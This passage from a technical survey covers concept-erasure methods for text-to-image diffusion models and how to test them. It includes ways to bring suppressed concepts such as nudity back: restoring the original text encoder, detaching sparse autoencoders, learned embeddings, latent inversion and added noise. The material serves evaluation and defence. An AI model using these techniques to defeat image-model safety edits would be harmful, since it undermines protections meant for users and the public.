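If fine-tuning raises one weight from 1.0 to 1.2, subtracting that change from the original weight with a = 1 gives 0.8. The method can alter every layer that fine-tuning altered, including those that handle only the picture, so it can change knowledge that UCE does not affect. The subtraction also doesn't depend on any particular prompt.

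This method trains only the strengthened model, which the developer then discards. It relies on the assumption that if a change to the weights strengthens a concept, the opposite change will weaken it, and no training loss measures whether the final model has lost the concept. The fine-tuning may also have mainly strengthened the link between the concept's name and pictures of it, in which case reversing the change would mainly weaken that link.

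### Editing the text encoder

Another group of methods leaves the denoiser unchanged and edits how the text encoder represents the concept. Diff-QuickFix (2023) changes a single matrix in the encoder's first block, using a formula that moves the representation of "Van Gogh" towards that of "painting". It targets that block because experiments traced several visual attributes to it.

Lee and colleagues found that this works less well for nudity. On a subset of I2P, Diff-QuickFix reduced the rate of flagged images from 24.8% to 7.1%. When they pushed the first block's output for the concept towards random directions instead, the rate fell to 0.75%, but the edited model also followed ordinary prompts much less closely, with its score for how well images match their captions dropping from 0.310 to 0.187. They attribute this to the first block's role in representing basic features that many concepts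 share.

Lee and colleagues' own method, High-Level Representation Misdirection (HiRM), changes only the weights of the encoder's first block but computes its loss from the output of the last block, where the encoder has combined the words into a full meaning. For each training prompt that contains the concept, the loss is the average squared distance between the encoder's final output for each word and a chosen destination, which can be a random direction or the output for a broader category. Nudity has no obvious broader category, so they estimate a nudity direction by comparing prompts with and without nudity, and subtract that direction from the original output.

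Text-encoder edits can use other signals. Xie and colleagues describe SafeText, which pushes the embeddings of unsafe prompts away from their old values and holds those of safe prompts in place. They also describe a few-shot method that retrains parts of the encoder with four real images per concept. This method has trouble with concepts that are abstract or closely tied to others, and they again give churches as an example. AdvUnlearn combines an ESD-style loss with adversarial training and, in its main version, applies both to the encoder.

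None of these methods can remove image knowledge from the denoiser, because they don't change its weights. HiRM's main practical advantage is that its edited encoder, as Lee and colleagues report, also suppresses concepts in Flux, a newer image model, with no further training. Flux's denoiser wasn't edited, so it must still hold whatever it held before. The suppression works only while prompts pass through the edited encoder, and CLIP's original weights are public, so someone running the model could put the original encoder back.

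### Suppressing features while the model runs

The remaining methods alter the denoiser's activations during generation, leaving the encoder and the denoiser themselves unchanged. They rely on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a long list of activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person would recognise, such as a bear or a cartoon style. Researchers can use these features to suppress a concept or to look for traces of it in an edited model.

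SAeUron does the second. Cywiński and Deja collected activations from selected cross-attention blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5 over 50 denoising steps. Each patch of the picture gives a vector x of 1,280 numbers. The autoencoder converts it into features and back:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b is a learned offset, and TopK keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoder is trained without concept labels, mainly by minimizing the squared difference between x and its reconstruction x̂.

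SAeUron scores each feature for a concept by taking its share of the total activation on images that show the concept and subtracting its share on images that don't. If a feature accounts for 8% of the activation on pictures of bears and 0.1% on other pictures, its score is 0.079. Most features score close to zero. During generation, whenever one of the highest-scoring features is more active than usual, SAeUron multiplies its activation by a negative number and by the feature's average activation on images of the concept. If the current activation is 3, the negative number is −1 and the average is 2, the new value is −6. The autoencoder then converts the features back into activations, and the denoiser continues from there.

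Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) build on this method in *SAEmnesia*. They point out that unsupervised training often splits a concept across several features, so finding the right set to suppress is hard work. SAEmnesia adds labels taken from the prompts and assigns one feature to each concept. Its loss is high when a concept is present but the assigned feature is weak. Another loss term discourages features for different kinds of concept, such as objects and styles, from rising and falling together. Suppressing a concept then requires changing only one feature, and Cassano and colleagues report that this reduces the search for good settings by 96.67%.

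Cywiński and Deja object that fine-tuning methods often "merely mask" concepts. They may well be right, but their own method, SAeUron, masks concepts by design. SAeUron and SAEmnesia train the autoencoder to represent the concept accurately and leave the model's weights unchanged, so neither training objective requires the model to lose its knowledge of how to draw the concept. Cassano and colleagues present this as an advantage because a developer can undo the erasure at any time, and they state that detaching the autoencoder "restores the original model exactly". If the model is open-weight, anyone with the files can also undo the erasure.

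## Testing the edited model with written prompts

A claim of suppression is about what a model draws from written prompts, so the obvious first test is to prompt the edited model and count how often the concept appears. The tester needs no access to the model's weights. The test has five steps:

1. Generate images from the base model to confirm that it produces the concept.
2. Fix a list of prompts and, for each prompt, the seeds. A seed is the number that determines the random noise from which an image starts.
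3. Generate images from both models with the same prompts, seeds and settings.
4. Run a detector on all the images and work out each model's recovery rate.
5. Look at a sample of the images, including some that the detector passed.

### The base model's own rate

A prompt can show whether an edit removed nudity only if the base model produces nudity from it. *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how reliably a prompt works by generating several images from it with different seeds and counting the share that a detector flagged. Most of the prompts in I2P, the usual test set for harmful content, scored low, especially those for nudity. If a prompt produces nudity in one image out of five, four-fifths of the images are clean even before the model is edited.

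The remedy is to divide by the base model's count:

relative reduction = 1 − (images with the concept after the edit / images with it before)

Suppose one edit cuts the number of images showing the concept from 20 in 100 to 10 on a weak set of prompts, and another cuts it from 90 to 45 on a strong set. Both reductions are 50%, but the recovery rates are 10% and 45%. A tester should report both the reduction and the recovery rate, since the recovery rate measures how often users will see the concept.

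Ren, Chen and colleagues also picked out prompts that work at least four times in five, 1,539 of them for nudity and 991 for other harmful content. Nine erasure methods scored similarly on these and on the full sets, with correlations of about 0.98, so using only these strong prompts can save a lot of computation. But prompts are often weak because their wording is indirect, and the correlation across nine methods could be high even if one of the edits fails on indirect wording.

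### Choosing prompts and seeds

With the same prompt and seed, the original and edited models start from the same noise, so any difference between their images comes from the edit. But one seed per prompt isn't enough. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports nudity counts for 200 prompts, first with one seed each and then with 20. The base model's rate barely changed, from 68.5% (137 of 200 images) to 67.5% (2,700 of 4,000). The rate for ESD rose from 4.5% (9 images) to 5.3% (212), and the rate for Receler, which adds adversarial training, rose from 3.5% (7) to 6.3% (251). With one seed, Receler looked better than ESD by only two images, which is too small a gap to show which method is better. With 20 seeds, it looked worse.

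I2P stands for "inappropriate image prompts". *Safe Latent Diffusion* explains that researchers built it by searching Lexica, a public collection of Stable Diffusion images and their prompts, for 26 keywords in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They took the prompts of up to 250 images per keyword. Because the search compared keywords with images, the prompts are often innocently worded, and an automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of them as toxic. But when Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated ten images per prompt, detectors flagged 39% of the images as inappropriate, with rates ranging from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images.

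I2P is therefore good at exposing edits that depend on a particular word. It is less suitable for measuring one concept, because most of the prompts are about something else. Averages over I2P also don't show how bad the results are for the worst prompts. *Safe Latent Diffusion* estimated the results of generating a batch of images from each of 25 prompts. With the base model, 96% of the images in the worst batch would be inappropriate on average. The strongest setting of the paper's steering method reduced the overall rate to 9%, but the figure for the worst batch was still 60%.

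### What the detectors count

NudeNet, the usual detector for nudity, looks for body parts in an image and gives each one a confidence score between 0 and 1. The tester chooses which body parts count and how high the score must be, and these choices vary between papers. Lee and colleagues and *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) use a threshold of 0.45, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses 0.8. *GEM* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.6 to score images but 0.2 to censor the ones it prints, so some images it counts as safe have black boxes on them.

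These choices greatly change the count even for an unedited model. Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 images with nudity from version 1.4 on I2P. On the same prompts, *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) used a threshold of 0.75 and six kinds of body part, and found 209 body parts in total.

The choice of which body parts count as nudity can even reverse a result. *ScaleErasure* (2026) reports NudeNet's detections on I2P for an autoregressive image model before and after an edit with UCE. The total fell by 38%, from 1,042 to 646. But 485 of the original detections were armpits, and those fell to 104. Ren, Chen and colleagues count only genitals, female breasts, buttocks and the anus, and by that list detections rose from 303 to 345. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) also counts armpits, feet, bellies and male chests, so by its standard the same edit was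 a moderate success.

Nudity detectors also make obvious mistakes. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested one on images chosen because they were easy to recognise, found both misses and false alarms, and doubted that it could measure erasure reliably. *VisualErase* (2026) shows how much such errors can matter. In two tests designed to bring nudity back, NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45 gave recovery rates of 19.5% and 30.5% for the paper's own edited model. A stricter rule, which required recognisable anatomy so that skin-coloured or censored images would not trigger it, gave zero in both. The paper attributes the difference to NudeNet's false alarms. That may be right, but on 83 images with human labels the stricter rule missed 4 of the 19 that showed nudity, so its zero rates don't rule out some recovered nudity.

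Q16 is the usual detector for other harmful content. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built it on CLIP with a set of images that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good. It correctly classified 96.3% of the clearly good and clearly bad images, but the test left out the neutral ones, which are presumably the hardest. Schramowski and colleagues deliberately made Q16 flag too much because they expected a person to review the results, a step that tests of erasure often skip. They also warn that its classifications may reflect the norms of the people who rated the images.

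According to *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Q16 and NudeNet together have a false-alarm rate of roughly 9%. They flagged about the same share of images under the paper's strongest setting, so that setting may have suppressed nearly all harmful images. False alarms also inflate the base model's 39%. If the detectors catch every harmful image and wrongly flag 9% of the harmless ones, the true rate t satisfies 0.39 = t + 0.09 × (1 − t), which gives about 33%.

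### Partial content and ruined images

A yes-or-no detector may not distinguish swimwear from explicit nudity, or a clothed person from noise. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* criticises the detectors NudeNet and Q16 for this. It instead uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, to label each image as safe, partial, full or not relevant. For nudity, "partial" includes swimwear and topless figures, and "not relevant" means that the image shows no person.

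The last label reveals a failure that the usual detectors miss. RECE, which edits weights by formula as UCE does, appeared to work very well on one set of 79 nudity prompts, where NudeNet flagged only 8.9% of its images. The vision-language model found no full nudity, but it also found no person in 45.6% of the images, compared with 3.8% for the base model. RECE had evidently damaged the model's response to these prompts well beyond nudity.

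Ren, Chen and colleagues measure a milder version of this damage by checking how well an image matches the rest of the prompt. If a developer has erased Mickey Mouse, the prompt "Mickey Mouse is eating a burger" should still produce an image of someone or something eating a burger. In one of their examples, an edit that removed Iron Man from a scene also removed the fireworks he was watching.

The four labels also have problems. The paper's headline "safety rate" adds safe and partial images together, so it counts a topless figure as a success and hides partial nudity much as a high threshold would. On one set of prompts, the unedited version 1.4 has a safety rate of 64.1%, although NudeNet flags 64.8% of the same images. Publishing all four counts would avoid this.

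The vision-language model also makes mistakes. On 328 images, its labels matched the majority vote of human raters 62.2% of the time, or 82.6% if safe and partial count as one label. It found 32 of the 34 images that people had labelled full, but it gave that label to 85 images in total, so most of its "full" labels were false alarms.

### Checking a sample by eye

A detector that works well on the base model's images may work badly on the edited model's, which can be stranger. *EMMA*, the benchmark of erasure methods, compared an object classifier's labels with human labels, using an overlap score that is 1 when the two sets match exactly. The score was 0.97 for images from the base model and 0.65 to 0.70 for images from models edited with ESD, UCE and MACE. The prompts may explain part of the drop, because the base model's prompts all named the object, while the edited models' prompts sometimes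 only described it. The score also covers every object in the picture, so it doesn't show how often the classifier missed the erased one.

Someone therefore has to look at images from the edited model, including unflagged ones. Suppose a detector flags 20 images out of 1,000. A reviewer checks all 20 and confirms 15, then checks 100 of the 980 unflagged images and finds the concept in 2. That suggests about 20 of the 980 contain it, so the best estimate for the full set is 35, compared with 15 from the flagged images alone. It also helps if the reviewer doesn't know which model made each image, a precaution *VisualErase* took for its human labels.

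### Naming a concept and describing it

*EMMA*, a paper from the computer vision conference CVPR 2026, tests whether erased concepts come back when a prompt describes them without naming them (an "implicit prompt"). The benchmark covers 206 concepts in five domains: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 brand logos and the 7 categories of unsafe content from I2P. It evaluates ESD, UCE, MACE and Concept Ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Forget-Me-Not on version 2.1.

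Five of its 13 metrics measure erasure. Two use the concept's name, either alone or fused with another word, as in "cutecat". The other three replace the name with a synonym (such as "kitten"), a short description, or a long description. For example, a dog is described as a loyal companion with a wagging tail. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions, and the researchers generated 30 images per prompt. They also asked four people to match 94 descriptions to concepts, with five options each time. The answers were right for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones, so people can generally tell what the prompts are about.

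*EMMA* scores erasure as the percentage of images without the concept. Subtracting that score from 100 gives the recovery rate, and applying the correction for the base model gives these results for MACE:

| Domain | Named: base → edited | Reduction | Long description: base → edited | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.3% → 1.4% | 99% | 76.8% → 29.5% | 62% |
| Unsafe content | 52.9% → 18.6% | 65% | 39.4% → 34.5% | 12% |
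| Celebrities | 89.7% → 2.7% | 97% | 7.5% → 2.4% | 68% |
| Art styles | 67.8% → 3.6% | 95% | 10.9% → 6.9% | 37% |
| Logos | 42.7% → 10.2% | 76% | 15.8% → 10.5% | 34% |

MACE almost completely stops the model from drawing an object when the prompt names it, but when the prompt describes the object at length, three in ten images still show it. For unsafe content, the reduction falls from about 65% to about 12% when the prompt is a long, indirect description, so the edited model produces such content nearly as often as the base model.

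False alarms could explain part of this second result, since *EMMA* uses NudeNet and Q16 to detect unsafe content, but they can't explain all of it. The detectors flagged 18.6% of the edited model's images for named prompts, so their false-alarm rate on those images is probably no higher than that. Even if the rate were 18.6% for every set of images, subtracting 18.6 points from both figures for long descriptions would leave 20.8% and 15.9%, a reduction of only 24%.

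The celebrity figures look excellent because Stable Diffusion usually can't draw a particular person from a description, even before editing. After a long description, only 2.4% of the edited model's images show the right person, but the figure for the unedited model is only 7.5%, so it already scores 92.5 out of 100 for "erasing" celebrities. Art styles and logos have the same problem to a lesser extent, so long descriptions are a demanding test only for objects and unsafe content.

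The correction also matters for comparisons between methods. For unsafe content by name, UCE improved on its base model more than Forget-Me-Not did, although UCE's final score is lower (62.4 versus 66.7). UCE started from 47.1 and reduced the recovery rate by 29%. Forget-Me-Not's base model, version 2.1, scores 66.2 without any edit, so Forget-Me-Not achieved almost nothing.

Other methods do better than MACE on some kinds of prompt. UCE leaves the object in 17.4% of images when the prompt names it, far more than MACE does, but in 26.2% when the prompt describes it, slightly fewer than MACE. This fits the earlier point that an edit to a name can spread to other text with overlapping embeddings. ESD is the best of the four methods on version 1.4 at suppressing unsafe content when prompts are long descriptions. Its recovery rate is 29.3%, a reduction of about a quarter.

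A recovery is stronger evidence when the description reveals less about what the concept looks like. Mentioning a wagging tail doesn't specify what a dog looks like, so a dog in the image is good evidence that the model retained the concept. The logo descriptions cover shapes, colours and lettering, so a model might follow them fairly well without having retained the logo.

The remaining eight metrics cover side effects, such as damage to similar concepts, image quality, speed and social bias. ESD, for example, raised the gender-bias score in all five domains, meaning its pictures of "a person" became more like its pictures of men than of women. Edited models also took longer to produce each image, but the number of calculations per image hardly changed, except with Concept Ablation, so most of the delay comes from how the test code runs the models.

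Researchers also use automated searches to find wording that brings an erased concept back. A model that does well on a fixed list of prompts may still produce the concept when given wording found this way.

### What zero detections prove

The earlier limit of 0.3% for 1,000 clean images comes from a general formula. If the true recovery rate is p and the images are independent, the chance of seeing no recoveries in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

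p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 images the limit is about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 images. The limit also rises if the detector misses some cases. With a miss rate of 4 in 19, as with the stricter rule in *VisualErase*, a 1% limit becomes about 1.3%.

Images from the same prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. Suppose a tester generates 30 images from each of ten prompts, and each prompt either always produces the concept or never does. The 300 images then amount to only ten trials. If none of them shows the concept, the 95% upper limit on the share of prompts that produce it is 26%. Real prompts fall between this extreme and full independence, so adding prompts is better than generating more images from each one.

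Finding no images of the concept is stronger evidence that the edit worked if the base model produces the concept often. If the base model produces it in 90% of images, finding none in 300 images from the edited model implies a reduction of at least about 99%. If the base rate is 5%, the same result implies a reduction of at least only about 80%. If the base rate is 1%, the result is weak evidence that the edit did anything, because the base model would also produce no images of the concept in about one in twenty tests of 300 images.

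## Testing with learned inputs and images

An edit that only breaks the link between the word "church" and pictures of churches can pass a test with written prompts, so testers also steer the model with inputs other than ordinary text. Several methods do this without changing the weights, and they differ in the access they need and in how much information about the concept they supply.

| Test | Access needed | Information supplied |
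|---|---|---|
| Learned embedding | Weights of the edited model or its base model | Example pictures, condensed into a short list of numbers |
| Masked picture | An editing tool that accepts images | Everything outside the mask |
| Unfinished picture | The base model, and control over the edited model's starting point | Layout and rough shapes |
| Inverted latent | Weights of the edited model or its base model | A whole picture in encoded form |
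| Extra noise | Control over the generation steps | Almost none |
| Classifier guidance | The latent at every step | Corrections from a classifier that has learned the concept |

Lu and colleagues ran most of these tests on the same set of edited models. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 13 concepts: ten objects, such as a church, a parachute and a French horn, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The methods include RECE, a formula edit related to UCE, and STEREO, which searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.

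The table below gives the percentage of images for which a classifier's top prediction was the erased concept. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts that the edit should not have affected.

| Method | Concept's name | Learned embedding | Automated prompt search | Unfinished picture (5 of 50 steps) | Unfinished picture (10 of 50 steps) | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
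| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

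These figures come from the May 2025 preprint. The version that Lu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025 added a test using classifier guidance. An unofficial online summary of that version gives the same rates as the preprint for most of the other tests, so those rates probably didn't change. Lu and colleagues trained ESD for only 200 steps, a fifth of the number in the original ESD paper, so ESD may work better than the table shows.

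### Embeddings learned from example pictures

Instead of writing a prompt, a tester can have a program search for an embedding that makes the model reproduce a set of example pictures. People normally use this technique, called textual inversion, to teach a model something new, such as what their own dog looks like.

Learned embeddings raised the recovery rate for UCE from 4.4% to 71.2%. This fits UCE's design, because a learned embedding can evoke the concept while overlapping little with the embeddings that UCE targeted.

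The high rate for UCE probably depends on something that UCE left in the model and that gradient ascent removed or blocked. Textual inversion can teach a model a new dog, so it could also have taught the edited model about churches, but the results for gradient ascent are some evidence against this. Lu and colleagues used 100 pictures per concept for every method, and with gradient ascent the rate stayed at 0.6%. Gradient ascent also damaged the model in general, but not enough to explain the gap. If the embedding had supplied everything and the model had only lost general drawing ability, the rate should have fallen roughly in line with accuracy on other concepts, from 71.2% to about 50% (71.2 × 52.2/75.0).

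The benchmark *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, December 2025) tested ESD, UCE and Receler on ten everyday categories, including airplanes, cats and trucks. Each embedding was learned from a single picture, and an object detector measured the recovery rate. The base model, again Stable Diffusion 1.4, produced the right object for 96.1% of plain prompts.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
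|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Embedding learned on the edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Embedding learned on the base model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Latent inverted on the edited model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Latent inverted on the base model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

The rates for plain prompts are higher than those Lu and colleagues reported, partly because the concepts and detectors differ. UCE's 18.5% is close to the 17.4% that *EMMA* found for named objects. Cars raise the average because they still appeared in 44% to 59% of images after erasure. Weng and colleagues suggest that cars are hard to suppress because they vary so much. The detector may also have accepted other vehicles as cars.

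Receler's adversarial training may be why it does better than the others with learned embeddings. Even so, its rate rises from 15.0% to 56.0% when the tester learns the embedding on the edited model itself. Such a test is "white-box", meaning it needs the model's weights. Weng and colleagues say testers rarely have them in practice. That is true of hosted models, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model has them.

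An embedding learned on the public base model is much less effective when used on the edited one. But when Weng and colleagues made small random changes to the example pictures, its success rate rose from 41.2% to 74.0% for ESD and from 35.7% to 54.2% for UCE, though it hardly changed for Receler. One failed embedding therefore doesn't prove that a hosted model is safe from this kind of input.

### Completing a masked or unfinished picture

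In Lu and colleagues' test with masked pictures, the edited model was given a picture of the concept with a blank square in the middle and had to fill in the square. The classifier then recognised the concept in 61.7% of the pictures for gradient ascent and 69.1% for UCE, with the other methods in between. The base model scored 77.7%, so at first sight all seven methods failed.

But the classifier judged the whole picture, which was 512 by 512 pixels, and the square was 225 by 225, only 19% of the area. The classifier could have recognised a church from the visible towers and walls, whatever the model painted in the square, so the rates are weak evidence about the edited models.

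Lu and colleagues also used CLIP to score how well the filled square alone matched the concept's name. The base model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, task vectors 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. This is a better measure, and it changes the ranking by putting ESD-u slightly ahead of gradient ascent. But the differences are small, and the scores for a single method have a standard deviation of about three points.

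In one example, the model edited with task vectors filled in missing parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* recognisably, although it had resisted learned embeddings. It may have done this by skilfully copying the colours and brushwork from the visible parts of the painting. Even so, the result matters to a developer who offers an editing tool and claims that users can't produce Van Gogh's style with it.

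Starting from unfinished pictures is a more informative test. The base model runs the first five or ten of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model finishes the picture. After five steps, the latent is still mostly noise, with a rough layout. In experiments by Balaji and colleagues, a second prompt could still override the first when 60% of the steps remained, so a picture only 10% finished should be easy to turn into something else. Models edited with UCE still completed these pictures as the erased concept 42.7% of the time.

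The unfinished picture alone can't explain that rate, because it led to a recovery only 1.1% of the time with gradient ascent and 2.4% with task vectors. With five more steps from the base model, STEREO's rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2%, while task vectors reached only 6.1%. The two had done equally well against learned embeddings, so a tester who used only embeddings would have missed this difference.

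The results for RECE were similarly split. An automated prompt search recovered the concept in only 7.2% of cases, but learned embeddings recovered it in 58.2% and unfinished pictures in at least 36.5%. The preprint describes RECE as looking robust until the picture tests, which is true only if one ignores the result for learned embeddings.

### Turning a picture back into noise

In *M-ErasureBench*, erased concepts return most often with inverted latents. Inversion runs the denoising steps backwards, from a finished picture to the noise that would produce it. The edited model then starts from this noise instead of random noise. When Weng and colleagues used the edited model for both inversion and generation, with an empty prompt, the concept returned more than 92% of the time for all three erasure methods. They conclude that current methods disrupt the alignment between text and images but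 don't fully erase concepts.

The conclusion may be right, but the rates above 92% hardly support it. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that an inverted latent contains the picture, and the test can succeed even with a model that has learned nothing. For example, a useless denoiser might give the same noise estimate for every latent at every step. Each step backwards would rescale the latent and add a fixed amount, and each step forwards would subtract that amount and undo the scaling. These changes cancel exactly, so the denoiser would reproduce any picture of a church and score 100% on this test without having learned anything about churches. Real denoisers change their estimates from step to step, so the cancellation is only approximate, but it is close enough for image-editing tools to rely on.

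Inverting images on the base model gives more useful results, because a different set of weights then has to turn the noise back into a picture, so the two steps no longer cancel exactly. UCE's rate hardly changes (95.2%), while ESD's falls to 57.3%. UCE edits only how the model responds to text, so with an empty prompt the edited model probably still behaves almost exactly like the base model. ESD seems to have changed what the model does without text.

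The rates also depend on the prompt. With inversion on the edited model, they were above 92% for the empty prompt, but in some cases not far above 50% when the prompt named the erased concept. Naming the object in a picture should make the picture easier for an unedited model to reproduce, but in these edited models it makes the object less likely to appear. This is expected if the edit trained them to avoid the concept when the prompt names it.

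An inverted latent is also an unusual threat, because the person using it already has the picture. The risk comes from altering the picture, for example by changing what a real person in a photograph is wearing. The benchmark measures whether the object still appears, so it doesn't show how well an edited model can produce new versions of the picture.

Weng and colleagues propose a defence called IRECE. At one point early in generation, it uses cross-attention to find the patches that respond most strongly to the concept's name, and replaces them with fresh noise. In the hardest case (latents inverted on the edited model, with an empty prompt), this reduced the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. All three reductions are larger than the "up to 40%" stated in the abstract.

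IRECE erases part of the information that the latent supplied, so it also serves as an accidental control for the test. The large drop in recovery suggests that much of the recovery depended on that information. In the 35% to 54% of cases where the object still appeared, the model either redrew it from its surroundings or used patches that the mask had missed.

Anyone who has the files can run the model without IRECE, as with other safeguards outside the weights. IRECE also needs a network that still connects the concept's name with the right image patches. The paper's main description uses the base model, so a developer would have to keep a model that has the concept in order to block it. The appendix instead uses the edited model's own attention in white-box tests. If that works, the edited model can still locate an airplane when given the word "airplane".

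### Extra noise and classifier guidance

Adding noise during generation supplies the least information of all these tests. The tester keeps the original prompt and adds random noise after each step, which can move the latent off the path that the edit taught the model to follow. This raised the recovery rate from 1.0% to 27.7% for ESD-u and from 3.6% to 30.7% for ESD-x.

The size of the increase is less certain, because Lu and colleagues generated 24 images per prompt with different amounts of noise and kept the one that CLIP scored as closest to the concept. Choosing one image from 24 supplies at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, of information, far too little to describe a church, but it gives the test 24 chances to succeed. If each image from an ordinary prompt had an independent 1.0% chance of showing the concept, as for ESD-u, the chance of at least one success in 24 would be 1 − 0.99²⁴,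 or 21%, even without extra noise. For UCE, with 4.4% per image, the same calculation gives 66%, three times the rate that the noise test found. Successes probably cluster on a few easy concepts, so the real figures would be lower, but the noise test's results should still be compared with the best of 24 ordinary images.

Lu and colleagues also compared samplers, the programs that carry out the denoising steps, which can be deterministic or can add some noise. They say that the deterministic version almost never produced the erased concepts. A standard random sampler produced them at rates of 13.0% for ESD-u, 20.4% for ESD-x and 16.9% for UCE. The extra noise raised these rates by about 15, 10 and 5 percentage points, assuming that each sampler had the same number of tries, which the preprint doesn't state. Anyone who tests an edited model with only a deterministic sampler may therefore miss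 recoveries that ordinary users will get by choosing another setting.

Lu and colleagues also sketch a mathematical proof that the chance of recovering the concept is above zero. They assume that some latents still carry weak signals of the concept and that random noise can push generation close to any of them. The proof shows very little, because random noise gives every possible picture some chance of appearing, even in a model that was never trained on pictures of churches. Only the measured rate of recovery can show that the concept is still there.

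In the preprint, Lu and colleagues describe cases where noise brought a concept back in models edited with gradient ascent or STEREO after text-based searches had failed. But on the project page for the conference version, they say this happened particularly with UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u. The later claim fits their averages better, because noise recovered little on average from models edited with gradient ascent or STEREO.

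Classifier guidance supplies far more information about the concept. The tester trains a small classifier to detect the concept in a half-finished latent, then adjusts the latent at every step to raise the classifier's confidence. If the concept is a church, the classifier has learned from examples what churches look like, so its guidance could in principle add parts of the church to the image.

The unofficial summary of Lu and colleagues' conference paper gives recovery rates of 45.6% for UCE, 47.8% for ESD-x, 33.3% for RECE, 30.2% for task vectors, 5.8% for STEREO and 3.7% for gradient ascent. These rates need checking against the paper. If they are correct, the classifier alone can't explain the recoveries, because it recovered the concept so rarely after gradient ascent. Task vectors again appear to resist this test much less well than they resist learned embeddings. Combining guidance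 with extra noise raised the recovery rate to 75.6% for UCE and 20.3% for STEREO, but left it at 4.1% for gradient ascent.

### Resistance and damage to other concepts

The methods that best resisted these tests also did the most damage to other concepts. The classifier recognised other concepts 75.0% of the time after an edit with UCE, but only 52.2% after gradient ascent and 52.8% after STEREO. Gradient ascent did this much damage even though Lu and colleagues stopped it early to limit the harm, after 60 training steps for most concepts and ten for two of them.

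The preprint calls these other concepts unrelated, but each edited model had to draw the remaining 12 concepts on the list, and some are related to the erased one. When Van Gogh was erased, for instance, the test included Picasso. A model that had really lost Van Gogh might get a little worse at other modern painters. But it shouldn't get worse at churches, and the preprint's examples show that gradient ascent and STEREO damaged images of churches too.

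Methods differ in how much they damage other concepts for a given level of resistance to recovery. With learned embeddings, the recovery rate was 31.8% for ESD-u and 65.9% for ESD-x, yet ESD-u's accuracy on other concepts was less than one point lower. Task vectors matched STEREO on the same test and kept 7.6 points more accuracy, although they did worse against extra noise. The study tested seven methods, each at a single strength, so its results don't establish how much damage is unavoidable.

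Lu and colleagues also examined what the models drew instead of the erased concept as the edit grew stronger. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images shifted steadily towards one consistent substitute. With both versions of ESD, they changed more abruptly and became a variety of unrelated images, much like those the base model produces from an empty prompt. Lu and colleagues take a steady shift to one substitute as a sign that the edit destroyed the concept while the prompt still guided the model towards something nearby. This is the weakest of their tests, and they concede that an edit which merely avoids a concept can also produce a consistent substitute, as Concept Ablation does by training the model to use one.

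### Controlling for supplied information

The simplest control is to measure how often the classifier recognises the concept in the supplied material alone. For a masked picture, this means running the classifier with the square left blank. If it recognised a church in 60% of such pictures, the 61.7% for gradient ascent would show that the model had added almost nothing. The same result would be strong evidence of retained knowledge if the baseline were 10%.

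Another control is to vary how much of the picture the test supplies. *Unlearning or Concealment?* (Sen Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, also had edited models complete pictures that the base model had started. It proposed two scores to track as the base model's share of the work grows. The concept retrieval score measures how closely the edited model's result matches the base model's. The concept confidence score measures how strongly the result is identified with the erased concept, so it distinguishes a picture that might show a church from one that clearly does, while a yes-or-no detector would count both as recoveries.

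Both scores eventually rise for any model, because a picture that the base model has nearly finished will show a church whichever model completes it. The test therefore compares how early they rise. If an edited model can complete a church after five steps, and a comparable model that never learned about churches needs twenty, the edited model has probably kept some knowledge of churches.

For inverted latents, the noise scores in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, which measure how typical the noise is, can serve as a control. If they are the usual negative log-likelihood, the formula for a latent of n numbers z is

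score = ½ Σz² + (n/2) ln 2π

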